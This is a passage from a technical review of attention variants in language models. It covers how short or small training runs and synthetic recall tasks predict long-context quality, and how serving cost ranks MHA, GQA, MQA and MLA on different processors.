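Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled test of this in *Cracks in the Foundation*. They trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens each, in sequences of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, and then extended the context with 10 billion tokens of longer texts. The models differed in their use of grouped-query attention (GQA) and sliding windows, their normalisation, and the length of their training sequences. Scores on HELMET, a set of tests on long texts, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at 32,000 tokens.

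Almost no measurement on short texts predicted those scores. The table gives each measurement's R², the share of the variation in scores between models that it explains.

| Measurement | R² with the HELMET score |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of pre-training | 0.29 |
| Loss at the end of the context extension | 0.06 |
| Average of 16 short development tests | 0.17 |
| HELMET at 8,000 tokens, before the extension | 0.32 |
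| Number of harmful design choices, out of four | 0.67 |

GQA was one of the harmful choices, even though Bertsch and colleagues enlarged the feed-forward layers to make up for the parameters it removes. Using fewer key-value heads than the usual eight lowered the HELMET score, and using more raised it. The model with 16 key-value heads had 8.1 billion parameters, compared with 7.7 to 7.8 billion for the others, which may account for some of its gain.

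GQA also interacted with other design choices. Adding sliding windows lowered scores by 1.1 points in a model without GQA, but by an average of 9 points in models with it. A developer who tested each change separately would have found both acceptable and missed the larger loss from combining them. All 26 models used the same learning rate and schedule, so part of the loss could come from tuning that suited some designs less well. However, three representative designs kept the same ranking under a different extension method, and in another test, extending with 50 billion tokens instead of 10 billion did not close the gaps.

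Head width can also affect performance on long texts with little change in the loss. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models with 0.6 and 3 billion parameters, keeping the cache size and sharing ratio constant. In the full-attention layers, some models had heads of width 128 and others had a quarter as many heads of width 512. The pre-training losses were close, but at 3 billion parameters the model with wide heads scored 50.9 on the recall benchmark RULER and the one with narrow heads scored 35.9. The designs can also have different labels even though their caches are the same size. At 0.6 billion parameters, the wide design counts as MQA because it has a single key-value head, while the narrow design is GQA-4.

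Ranking designs by loss can therefore be misleading for long texts. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) reports that at 512,000 tokens, a larger model with fewer key-value heads can reach the same loss with less than a tenth of the memory. The gain from removing heads is relatively small at shorter lengths, so experiments on short texts understate the saving. But equal loss doesn't guarantee equal recall, and Bertsch and colleagues found that the harm from removing key-value heads shows up in recall.

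Compressed attention doesn't always do worse than MHA when training sequences are longer. O'Neill and colleagues trained 512M models on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and GQA, MLA and MQA had lower losses than MHA, by 0.036, 0.026 and 0.012 respectively. They suggest that compression acts as a regulariser, limiting overfitting. That seems unlikely, because the models trained on 50 billion tokens from a much larger collection and rarely saw a text twice. Poorer training of the MHA model is a simpler explanation.

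The most direct check is to extend the context of every candidate and then test recall. Each extension in the 7-billion-parameter experiments used 7% as many tokens as pre-training, although longer texts need more computation per token.

### Early leads that disappear

A variant can lead early in training because it learns faster, then lose that lead because it can represent less. In a hypothetical example, the part of the loss due to unfinished training is 0.50 after one billion tokens and is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of tokens. One variant learns as much from each token as the other does from 1.1 tokens, but the loss it approaches with further training is 0.010 higher.

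| Training tokens | Gain from faster learning | Net lead of the faster variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.016 | +0.006 |
| 3.8 billion | 0.010 | 0 |
| 100 billion | 0.003 | −0.007 |

Short runs therefore favour variants that are easy to train. Among the standard variants, they probably disadvantage MLA, which learned more slowly than the others in the tensor product attention experiments. Published learning curves rarely show one attention variant clearly overtaking another. The closest case so far is Su's model with shared keys and values, which caught up with partly rotary MQA only near the end of training.

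Comparing variants at equal training time adds another bias towards designs that train faster. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) measured this bias in looped language models, which pass a text through the same layers several times. One version learned from its last eight passes and the other from only its last four, which left time for more training tokens. In models with 144 million parameters, the faster version's advantage shrank with a larger time budget. Across three seeds, the benefit of the extra tokens fell by 0.020 to 0.025 in loss, while the penalty for learning from fewer passes fell by only 0.003 to 0.006. Extra tokens lower the loss most while it is still falling steeply, so any variant that saves training time will look better in a short test than in a long one.

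Checkpoints saved partway through one long run can misrank designs, because the learning rate is still high and lowering it at the end of training reduces the loss by an amount that can differ between designs. Wang and colleagues found that rankings can reverse during this final phase, so they compare only models that have completed it. The looped-model researchers likewise did a separate run for each training length. A developer who wants to test for an early lead should also do separate runs of at least two lengths, each with a complete learning-rate schedule.

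Some abilities also appear suddenly after a long period without progress. Short runs can therefore end just after the jump for one variant and just before it for another, even though both would eventually perform equally well. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) describes this problem on recall tasks, in models with 78,000 parameters trained for 2,000 steps. It suggests recording when each run makes the jump and repeating the ranking with a second schedule and batch size.

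In the long-context experiments, short training ranked two designs correctly but understated the gap between them. Bertsch and colleagues extended the context length of both after 70, 140 and 280 billion tokens of training and after 2 trillion. The same design was ahead each time, but the gap was smallest at 70 billion, so they trained all their other models to 140 billion.

### Noise, guessing and lucky checkpoints

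The coding-model company Poolside measured seed noise for its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). It trained test models with 16.6 billion parameters, 2.3 billion of them active per token, on 335 billion tokens. Across five reruns of the baseline, the average score on ten short-text benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.0026, where a perfect score is 1, so Poolside treats differences below about 0.005 as noise.

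That threshold is fairly lenient. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.0026 × √2, or 0.0037, so two identical designs would differ by more than 0.005 about one time in six. The 0.0026 is itself a rough estimate, because it comes from only five reruns. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0016 to 0.0075.

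In one borderline comparison by Poolside, a design with 512-token windows in three quarters of its layers scored 0.5449, and one with full attention in every layer scored 0.5389. The windowed design scored lower on texts of 32,000 tokens (0.285 against 0.308) but higher again at 128,000 (0.304 against 0.290). The long-text averages cover only four tasks each, and Poolside gives no noise estimate for them, so the changes in ranking could be a real effect of length or chance. The two designs also differ in gating and rotary embedding, so even a real effect could not be attributed to the windows alone.

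Long-text scores can be very noisy. Tokui and colleagues trained each of their 0.6-billion-parameter designs three times, and the standard deviation of the RULER score ranged from 2.6 to 7.8 points. The widest heads beat the narrowest by 10 points on average, but the standard error of that difference is 5.6 points. At 3 billion parameters, the widest heads also beat the narrowest, by 15 points, but each design was trained only once. Comparing designs on long-text recall therefore requires more repeated runs than comparing them on loss.

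Many benchmarks are also too hard for small models. After further training on instructions and exam questions, the five 128M models of O'Neill and colleagues scored between 25% and 30% on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%. They solved at most 1.3% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The fifth test, the programming benchmark HumanEval, therefore had a large influence on the average. MHA led MQA by 17.9% to 17.3% across all five tests, but without HumanEval, MQA would lead by 21.1% to 20.2%. Before using benchmarks to rank small models, a developer should check that the models score well above chance on each one and that removing any single one doesn't change the order.

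At 6.3B, loss and test scores conflict in the opposite direction. MQA had the lowest loss of the four standard variants but also the lowest test average, at 33.4% compared with 38.8% for MHA. Judged by loss alone, MQA overtakes MHA somewhere between 2.5 and 6.3 billion parameters. That is hard to believe given MQA's test scores and smaller parameter count, and because MHA stayed ahead up to 13 billion parameters in the models trained on code. With only one published loss for each design, an unusually good MQA run or a poor MHA run could have produced the reversal.

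Even within one run, the result depends partly on which checkpoint the researcher evaluates. Poolside reduces this variation in its finished models by averaging the weights of the last ten checkpoints, counting recent ones more heavily. This smooths out fluctuations late in training, but it can't remove differences between seeds, because all the checkpoints come from the same run.

Noise in small, short runs can also hide differences that matter in larger or longer ones. *Summer-22B* (Ryu and Han, 2025) compared five attention designs for a video-generation model, including standard attention, MLA, and differential attention, which subtracts one pattern of attention weights from another. At 100 million parameters and 10,000 training steps, with tuned learning rates, the designs differed by less than the variation between repeated runs. Ryu and Han chose standard attention and focused on data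 and optimisation, but they caution that differences could still emerge in larger models or longer training.

The one difference was that differential attention, which had looked promising in small models, became unstable during training at billions of parameters. Ryu and Han didn't look for the cause. Running more seeds at 100 million parameters would have measured the tie more precisely, but probably wouldn't have revealed the instability. Training the small models at much higher learning rates might have revealed it, since Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the failures of large models in small ones that way.

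## Small synthetic tasks as predictors of large-scale results

Small models trained on ordinary text often score alike even when their designs differ, because predicting the text seldom requires the skill that separates them. Researchers can instead train tiny models on program-generated examples of a single skill, such as recalling an earlier item, copying a sequence or following a chain of links, and compare how well each design learns it. Two designs that differ by two points on a benchmark can then differ by 90% accuracy to 5%, in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. This helps a developer only if the design that does better on the task also makes the better large language model.

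### Recall and multi-step lookup

The best-known task is associative recall. In the version that Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, introduced, the model reads a list of letters, each followed by a number, and then sees the letters again in a different order:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The correct answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The pairs change in every example, so the model can't store them in its weights and has to find them in the text.

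A harder task chains several lookups. For example, the input might list the links D→B, A→C, B→A and C→D in random order, and the model must name the item two steps after A. The answer is D, because A leads to C and C leads to D. The model must answer without writing down the intermediate step. With one step, the task is ordinary recall, and each further step adds another lookup.

### What earlier task suites predicted

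Arora and colleagues trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some used attention, and others used gated convolutions, which combine learned filters with multiplication. The gated convolutions trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. On average, 82% of the gap came from 6.4% of the tokens, those that completed a rare word pair from earlier in the same text. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a gated-convolution model 20 times its size.

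This was a surprise because gated convolutions had solved earlier recall tasks perfectly, so a developer relying on those tasks would have predicted a tie with attention. The earlier tasks had one question per input and usually fewer than 50 symbols. Arora and colleagues used many questions per input and 8,192 symbols. On their task, attention solved inputs of 64 to 512 tokens with a width of 64, while the gated convolutions needed a width at least equal to the input length to exceed 90% accuracy.

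*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 designs on six tasks, including recall, selective copying and compression, and compared the scores with results from more than 500 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Designs with higher average task scores tended to reach lower perplexity for the same training compute. The relationship was strong among successive versions of one convolutional design, Hyena, but noisier between unrelated designs. Scores on the memorisation task did not predict perplexity, probably because they varied little between designs.

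Poli and colleagues also found that pure attention did worse than the convolutional and recurrent designs when the language models were trained on single bytes. The ranking was different with ordinary tokens, so a single average score on the synthetic tasks can't predict both rankings.

### Canon layers and the tasks behind them

The strongest test so far comes from two works by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, a researcher who ran the experiments at Meta. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, used five tasks:

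- **Depo** requires multi-step lookup, as in the example with links.
- **Brevo** requires the model to list everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a valid order.
- **Capo** measures how many facts from invented biographies a model stores per parameter.
- **Mano** requires arithmetic with several operations and no written working.
- **Lano** requires sentences that obey an artificial grammar.

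Each task except Capo had three difficulty levels and four model sizes, with 8 or 12 layers and a width of 512 or 768. Capo covered a wider range of sizes. Allen-Zhu trained all designs on the same data and kept the best result from several learning rates. The tasks are also noisy, and on Mano smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. The pattern across all twelve combinations is therefore more reliable than any single result.

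The tasks led Allen-Zhu to Canon layers, which give each token direct access to the three tokens before it. If h(t) is the vector at position t, a Canon layer computes

h′(t) = h(t) + w₀⊙h(t) + w₁⊙h(t−1) + w₂⊙h(t−2) + w₃⊙h(t−3)

where the w's are learned vectors and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The full version has four of these inside every transformer layer but adds less than 0.5% to the parameters of a small model and at most 0.15% at 1.3 billion parameters or more.

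The recall task shows why this could help. In the sequence "A 4", the A can't attend to the 4, because attention only covers the current and earlier positions. A transformer therefore usually needs two attention layers. The first copies information about A into the position of the 4, and the second lets a later A attend to that position. A Canon layer does the copying without attention.

On Depo, a standard transformer trained on up to eight steps was almost always wrong at four steps. With Canon layers, it was right more than half the time at eight. This gain is too large to be explained by saving one attention layer, and in some runs Canon layers made no difference to how fast the model learned one-step lookup. Allen-Zhu concludes that Canon layers speed up the learning of deeper lookups, and that a standard transformer could eventually catch up with enough training. The tasks thus compare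 how fast designs learn with a fixed amount of training, a factor in rankings that expressiveness theorems leave out.

Canon layers also changed the ranking of recurrent models, which replace attention over all earlier tokens with a fixed-size memory. Gated linear attention, the simplest of those tested, managed only one step on Depo. With Canon layers it managed four, and it matched or beat the more elaborate Mamba-2. When Allen-Zhu removed the short convolution built into Mamba-2, its results fell to the level of gated linear attention without Canon layers. Mamba-2's advantage in the published designs therefore came mostly from mixing neighbouring tokens, not from its memory.

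### The differences vanish at 1.3 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, a common scale for academic work, and most of the differences disappeared. Across eight seeds of the same standard transformer, scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, and by up to 9 on FDA, which requires the model to extract facts from documents. Most gains from Canon layers were smaller than this variation. Only large effects remained visible, such as the benefit to models without position encoding.

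This null result applies more to benchmark scores than to loss. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was fairly stable across the same seeds, and Hu and colleagues found that loss varied by less than 0.001 at a similar model size. Ranking attention variants by loss can therefore detect much smaller gaps than ranking them by benchmark scores, although a lower loss doesn't guarantee better recall.

### Sixty-four runs with up to 8 billion parameters

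Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) repeated the comparison with at least ten times as many tokens. It trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a filtered and partly rewritten collection of web text. Sixteen of the models were transformers, in eight pairs where one model had Canon layers and the other did not. Both models in a pair had the same data, data order, seed and learning rate.

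The model with Canon layers had the higher average over 13 benchmarks in all eight pairs. The table gives the better score from two learning rates for each benchmark, and shows how many fewer tokens the Canon model needed to reach the other model's final MMLU score.

| Parameters, tokens | Average score, without and with Canon | MMLU, without and with Canon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, 1 trillion | 57.7, 58.9 | 44.5, 47.0 | 25% |
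| 1.3B, 2 trillion | 57.7, 58.7 | 45.5, 46.8 | 37% |
| 3B, 1 trillion | 62.3, 63.8 | 53.2, 56.1 | 32% |
| 8B, 1 trillion | 66.9, 67.7 | 60.6, 62.4 | 28% |

At 8 billion parameters, the estimated saving stays between 25% and 34% when the curve is smoothed differently or the target score changes slightly. There is also an advantage in loss. After 1 trillion tokens, the loss gap on Wikipedia text, calculated from the published perplexities, was 0.037 per word at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.032 at 3 billion and 0.044 at 8 billion. The ranking was therefore stable over this range, and the gap showed no sign of shrinking.

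The small tasks had predicted this gain when benchmarks at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens could not detect it. The larger runs also used better data, so it is unclear whether the extra tokens or the better data made the gain visible. The Canon models also differed in applying rotary embedding to only a quarter of each head, so the gain can be attributed only to the two changes together. Su's experiments suggest that partial rotation can help by itself.

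### A lead that belonged to another component

The other 48 runs compared three recurrent designs with and without extra Canon layers. The most informative pair is gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, which differ in how they update their memory S when they read a key k and a value v:

Gated linear attention: S(t) = S(t−1)·Diag(α) + v kᵀ

Gated DeltaNet: S(t) = α S(t−1) + β (v − α S(t−1) k) kᵀ

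Gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet both use α to control forgetting. Gated linear attention adds each new key-value pair to its memory. Gated DeltaNet reads what its memory already returns for the key and writes only a correction, whose strength is β. Allen-Zhu used improved versions of both and gave them equal memory, the same split of parameters and the same training batches. The table shows Gated DeltaNet's lead in percentage points.

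| Size | Average score, without Canon | Average score, with Canon | MMLU, without Canon | MMLU, with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | +1.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | −0.4 |
| 3B | +0.7 | 0.0 | +2.8 | +1.3 |
| 8B | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.8 | +1.0 |

Without the extra Canon layers, one design led by up to 1.1 points, which a developer would have credited to the correction rule. With them, the two designs were within 0.3 points of each other, so most of the lead seems to have come from better access to neighbouring tokens. At 8 billion parameters the change in the average is only 0.2 points, which could easily be noise. The training losses are better evidence, because the two designs' curves nearly coincided at every size once both had Canon layers.

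The correction rule may still have some value, since Gated DeltaNet kept a lead of about one point on MMLU at the two larger sizes. But that lead is uncertain, because MMLU scores moved by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints of a single run. Comparisons of attention variants also risk crediting the wrong component. In the models that Liu and colleagues trained, gating cut MLA's lead over GQA by more than half.

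### Skills that the benchmarks missed

With Canon layers, both gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet had higher benchmark averages than the transformers at every size, but they were much worse at finding a fact in a text. Allen-Zhu tested this by scattering five sentences, each giving a person's birth year, through unrelated Wikipedia text. The model had to complete a sentence with the first person's birth year. Guessing among the five years would give 20% accuracy.

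Without the unrelated text, every model scored at least 99%. With 2,000 tokens of it, the best recurrent model with 8 billion parameters scored 68%, while both transformers of that size scored over 97%. With 4,000 tokens, the best recurrent model fell to 50%, while the transformer with Canon layers scored 95%. Five names and years would easily fit in the recurrent memory, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the drop.

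Perplexity also did not reveal the problem, since all the 8-billion-parameter recurrent models predicted Wikipedia text better than the standard transformer did. Nor did a popular retrieval test in which the model must find a "magic number" in a long text. Every model scored above 99% at 500 tokens, probably because the sentence containing the number stands out from the surrounding text.

The prediction about multi-step lookup remains untested because nearly every large model was guessing, so the scores can't be used to rank the designs. On Depo, transformers with Canon layers handled two to four times as many steps as recurrent models with Canon layers. In the large runs, Allen-Zhu used a two-step question: one sentence gives Ann's birth year, another says that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and the model must give Bob's birth year. There were three possible years, so guessing would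 score 33%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 unrelated tokens.

### Does the choice of task decide the winner?

Allen-Zhu argues that synthetic tasks distinguish designs better than web pretraining does. Runs with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens cost roughly $100,000 each and still didn't show which designs were better at two-step questions. A synthetic run costs 100 to 1,000 times less than one of these. The saving per comparison is smaller, because one version of the Depo task takes 48 runs for each design (three difficulties, four sizes and four learning rates). Those 48 runs take about 500 to 6,000 GPU-hours by Allen-Zhu's figures, against 80,000 for two 8-billion-parameter runs.

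The main objection is that the choice of tasks determines which architecture ranks first. Allen-Zhu excluded recall and copying as too shallow, while Poli and colleagues built most of their suite around them. Even within Allen-Zhu's suite, the ranking depends on the task. With Canon layers everywhere, recurrent models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than transformers, but transformers could follow more reasoning steps. Any overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each skill is given.

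Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found that a synthetic task and language modelling can favour different designs. DeltaNet uses the correction rule, which can overwrite stored information, but its memory as a whole doesn't fade over time. On multi-query recall, it learned faster than the designs whose memory fades and did better on the harder settings. In language models with 340 million parameters, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, which combine the correction rule with fading, had lower loss than DeltaNet, even on tokens that depend on recall. One plausible reason is that the model may need any pair in the recall task later, whereas much of a real text soon stops being useful.

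The same work shows how much the training data matters. A single DeltaNet layer trained directly on recall retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a text of 16,000 tokens, so its memory can hold far more than five birth years. Ordinary text provides little training in recall, because only 1.7% of the tokens in Lindqvist and Orvieto's web text completed a rare pair that had appeared earlier. Stronger training on recall during the last fifth of the run closed the long-distance gap to a normally trained attention model but slightly worsened general prediction. A synthetic task therefore measures what a design can learn from data that exercises the skill, and a ranking on web text depends on how often the text does so.

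The 64 runs partly address the objection, because benchmarks and retrieval tests outside the suite confirmed several of its predictions. But Allen-Zhu designed the tasks, the Canon layers and the large runs, and added the Gated DeltaNet experiments to Part 4.1 only after its first version, so the clearest success is the prediction that Canon layers help transformers. The large runs also left out designs that had done badly on the tasks, such as ALiBi, which handles position by penalising attention to distant tokens, so they can't show how often such designs would have succeeded at scale. For multi-step lookup, the claim that synthetic tasks rank designs better is still a forecast, since no large run has confirmed the ranking.

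### No direct test of MHA, GQA and MLA

No published synthetic suite seems to compare MHA, GQA and MLA directly. Allen-Zhu's small transformers all use MHA. The large ones use MHA at 1.3 and 3 billion parameters and GQA-8 at 8 billion. Both models in each pair use the same variant, so the runs don't compare MHA with GQA.

The closest result is in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), which proves that splitting a simplified one-layer Mamba-2 into MQA-style heads can worsen recall, even though total query width increases. The proof concerns a fixed-size recurrent memory, in which stored pairs interfere with one another. Softmax attention keeps a separate key for every token, so the result doesn't carry over to MQA in a transformer.

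The variants would probably score about the same on existing recall tasks, because attention already solves these tasks at a width of 64. Sharing keys should matter only when the model has to look up the same token in many different ways. Even then, an MQA key can hold several attributes in different dimensions, and each head's query can select the relevant one. To separate the variants, a task would need enough attributes to fill the shared key.

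The small models would also have to compress their keys and values as heavily as large models do. With the usual settings, MQA and MLA compress less in small models, so both would look safer on the task than they might be at scale.

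## Serving speed, memory and what deployed models use

A developer choosing an attention variant for a large model has to consider the cost of running it as well as how well it predicts. The ranking by running cost depends on the processor, the number of processors sharing the work, the length of the texts and the number of users, so it can reverse while the ranking by loss stays the same.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

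During generation, a processor can read from memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. The roofline model turns this into an upper limit on speed:

operations per second ≤ min(peak arithmetic speed, intensity × memory bandwidth)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations performed per byte read. The memory and arithmetic limits on speed are equal at an intensity called the ridge, which is the processor's peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits speed below the ridge, and peak arithmetic speed limits it above.

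Meng and Pan compare two Nvidia processors with very different ridges. The H800 can do 989 trillion operations per second and read 3.35 terabytes per second, so its ridge is about 295. The H20-3e, an export-restricted processor, reads faster (4.8 terabytes per second) but can do only 148 trillion operations per second, so its ridge is about 31.

The intensity of attention depends on how many heads use each cached number. With 16-bit numbers, it is about 1 operation per byte for MHA and about m for GQA with m query heads per key-value head. In MLA with absorption, all heads read the same latent. For each cached token, a head does 576 multiply-adds to get the score and 512 more for the output, or 2,176 operations if each multiply-add counts as two. With 128 heads, that makes about 279,000 operations for 1,152 bytes, or 242 operations per byte. This is just below the H800's ridge but almost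 eight times the H20-3e's.

### Two ways to run the same model

GQLA is the form of MLA with shared up-projections. The same trained GQLA model can run like MLA (the latent path) or like GQA (the grouped path). Both paths give the same output apart from rounding, so comparing them isolates differences in serving speed and memory use.

With 128 query heads in eight groups, the latent path caches 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, and the grouped path caches 5,120. The grouped path would need only 4,224 bytes if the existing software stored the rotary key once instead of copying it for every group. The table shows roofline estimates in microseconds for one layer and one text of 8,192 tokens.

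| Processor and path | Reading memory | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| H800, latent | 2.82 | 2.31 |
| H800, grouped | 12.52 | 0.68 |
| H20-3e, latent | 1.97 | 15.42 |
| H20-3e, grouped | 8.74 | 4.53 |

Each step takes at least as long as the larger number in its row. The latent path should therefore be about 4.4 times as fast on the H800, and the grouped path about 1.8 times as fast on the H20-3e.

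Large models usually run on several processors, often with each layer's heads divided among them, which favours the grouped path. With eight processors, each stores and reads only its own group's keys and values, or 640 bytes per token. On the latent path, every head needs the whole latent, so each processor still stores and reads 1,152 bytes. The grouped path reads less per processor when the heads are split across more than about 4.4 processors (5,120/1,152).

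Meng and Pan measured the speed of the attention software on 128 texts of 8,192 tokens each. The table gives thousands of queries per second on each processor, where a query is one new token position.

| Processor and path | No split | Two-way | Four-way | Eight-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800, latent | 261 | 306 | 310 | 313 |
| H800, grouped | 75 | 148 | 291 | 558 |
| H20-3e, latent | 47 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
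| H20-3e, grouped | 101 | 194 | 376 | 742 |

On the H800, the latent path is faster than the grouped path on one processor but slower when split across eight. The order changes between four and eight processors, as the byte count predicts. At eight, the grouped path is 1.79 times as fast, close to the ratio of 1,152 to 640 bytes. On the H20-3e, the grouped path is faster in every case.

Meng and Pan simulated the splits by giving a single processor the share of the work it would have had, so the figures leave out communication between processors. The figures also depend on the software. In the eight-way case on the H20-3e, the roofline model predicts a 1.8-fold advantage for the grouped path, but the measured advantage was 7.8-fold. By the roofline estimate, the grouped software reached about 80% of its maximum speed there, and the latent software less than 20%. The latent software hardly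 got faster beyond a two-way split, as would happen if it always did the arithmetic for at least 64 heads. Better software could therefore close much of the gap.

The advantage was much smaller in a complete system. Meng and Pan served a converted 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on eight H20-3e processors, with inputs of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. With the same number of texts processed at once, the grouped path generated 22% to 35% more tokens per second. At 16,000 tokens, its smaller cache per processor also made room for 72 texts at once instead of 40, which raised the gain to 50%. However, the conversion had nearly doubled the model's perplexity, so a developer can't get this speed from an ordinary MLA model without making its predictions worse.

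Two other serving choices can change the ranking. Some systems draft a token ahead and check it together with the next one, so each reading of the cache serves two queries. On one H800, this nearly doubled the grouped path's speed, from 75,000 to 148,000 queries per second, but added only 4% to the speed of the latent path, which was already close to the arithmetic limit. The speed in generated tokens also depends on how often the draft is right. The other choice is to give each processor whole texts instead of a share of the heads, which avoids copying the latent. The latent path would then keep its smaller cache however many processors there were.

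MQA has the same problem as the latent path when developers divide the heads across processors, because every processor needs a copy of the single key-value head. Ainslie and colleagues gave this as another reason to prefer GQA for large models. They timed T5-XXL, a large text-to-text model, on eight of Google's TPU processors. It took 1.51 seconds per sample with MHA, 0.28 with GQA-8 and 0.24 with MQA, and the average task scores were 47.2, 47.1 and 46.6. GQA-8 gave nearly all of MQA's speedup with almost no loss of quality.

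### When a larger MQA model is faster

These timings compare models with the same depth and width. A fairer test gives the faster variant enough extra parameters to reach the same loss. Athiwaratkun and colleagues did this on Nvidia A100 processors with an MHA model of 1.077 billion parameters and an MQA model of 1.193 billion, following their estimate that MQA needs about 10% more parameters.

When generating one text at a time, the MQA model took longer per token than the MHA model for texts shorter than about 2,500 tokens, because it had more weights to read. It was faster on longer texts because its time per token hardly rose with length, while the MHA model's rose steadily.

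We can estimate this threshold by finding the length at which the extra weights equal the saving in cache:

n* = (N₂ − N₁) / [b · (c₁ − c₂)]

N₁ and N₂ are the parameter counts of the MHA and MQA models, c₁ and c₂ are how many numbers each model caches per token across all layers, and b is the number of texts processed together. Here c₁ is 61,440 and c₂ is 4,096, so n* is about 2,000 tokens for a single text. This may agree with the measurement partly by luck, since each step took around 10 milliseconds, several times longer than an A100 needs to read the weights.

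By the same formula, the threshold falls sharply as the model serves more users at once, because their texts share the weights but not the cache. With eight texts, it drops to about 250 tokens.

The speed ranking also depends on how many tokens the model generates. Processing the prompt involves a lot of arithmetic per byte read from memory, so a smaller cache doesn't help there and the larger MQA model is slightly slower. When generating 15 tokens, its total time could still be higher than the MHA model's, but at 256 tokens it was clearly faster on long prompts.

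Better software can reduce that advantage. When a service generates several answers to the same prompt, ordinary software reads the prompt's cache separately for each answer. Athiwaratkun and colleagues wrote a version that reads it once for all of them, which made MHA about as fast as MQA, or faster, for up to 64 answers at a time. The method doesn't help when users send different prompts.

### Why the cache matters less in wider models

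A layer of width D has about 12D² parameters and, with MHA, caches 2D numbers per token, so the ratio of cache to weights for b texts of n tokens is

2Dnb / 12D² = nb / 6D

For a single text, the key-value cache grows as large as the layer weights at about 12,000 tokens in a model of width 2,048 and at about 49,000 tokens in a model of width 8,192.

This changes the text length at which MQA becomes worthwhile. If MQA needs 10% more parameters at every size, the extra weights are about 1.2D² per layer and the cache saving is nearly 2D per token, so the threshold is about 0.6D/b tokens. For one text, it rises from about 1,200 tokens at a width of 2,048 to about 4,900 at 8,192. A speed test on a small model would therefore exaggerate MQA's benefit in a large one, even if MQA's quality handicap were the same at every size.

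The cache still matters a lot in busy services. An MHA model of width 8,192 that processes 32 texts at once reads as much cache as weights when each text is only about 1,500 tokens long.

### Choosing heads and model size together

Since extra parameters and extra cache are partly interchangeable, a developer can look for the cheapest combination that reaches a given loss. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* does this with two cost formulas. For a model with N parameters, ℓ layers and heads of width d, generating a token after a text of n tokens requires approximately

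memory = N + 2nℓd × key-value heads

operations = 2N + 4nℓd × query heads

The method drops the usual rule that the query heads' combined width must equal the model's width, so a developer can use fewer query heads to save arithmetic and fewer key-value heads to save memory. The researchers trained models of 3 million to 1.2 billion parameters with 21 combinations of query and key-value head counts. For each combination, they fitted a scaling law, L = (a/N)^β + E, and solved it for the smallest model that would reach the target loss. They then chose the combination with the lowest combined use of memory and arithmetic, weighted to suit their own hardware.

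The table shows some of the recommended numbers of query heads and key-value heads. For comparison, models with Llama 3's head arrangement reach a loss of 2.615 at 1 billion parameters, 2.448 at 3 billion and 2.362 at 8 billion.

| Target loss | Text of 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 32 and 2 | 16 and 1 | 8 and 1 |
| 2.6 | 32 and 8 | 16 and 2 | 8 and 1 |
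| 2.4 | 32 and 32 | 32 and 8 | 32 and 4 |

For longer texts, the recommended design is a larger model with fewer heads. The recommended amount of key-value sharing falls with the target loss, and at 8,000 tokens it goes from 16 query heads per key-value head to MHA. The most efficient variant therefore changes with scale, although the losses follow smooth curves.

The bottom row is the least certain because it extrapolates to models several times larger than any the researchers used for fitting, and they considered no more than 32 heads. The cost formulas also assume that the model processes one text at a time. If many users shared the weights, the cache would matter more and the best design would probably have fewer key-value heads.

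The main example compares two models at a context length of 128,000 tokens. One has 1.2 billion parameters and Llama 3's head arrangement, and the other has 1.8 billion parameters, eight query heads and one key-value head. The fitted laws predict the same loss for both, but the larger model needs 51% less memory and 58% less arithmetic. When the researchers trained both designs, the larger model processed 60% more tokens per second and scored about the same as the smaller one on common-sense tests (45.5% against 45.7%).

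It also did slightly better at finding a fact in a long text, but at 128,000 tokens the scores were 6.7% and 5.2%, so neither model could really do the task. The comparison therefore can't rule out the harm to recall that Bertsch and colleagues found when they removed key-value heads from much larger models. The researchers also tuned the learning rate only for MHA.

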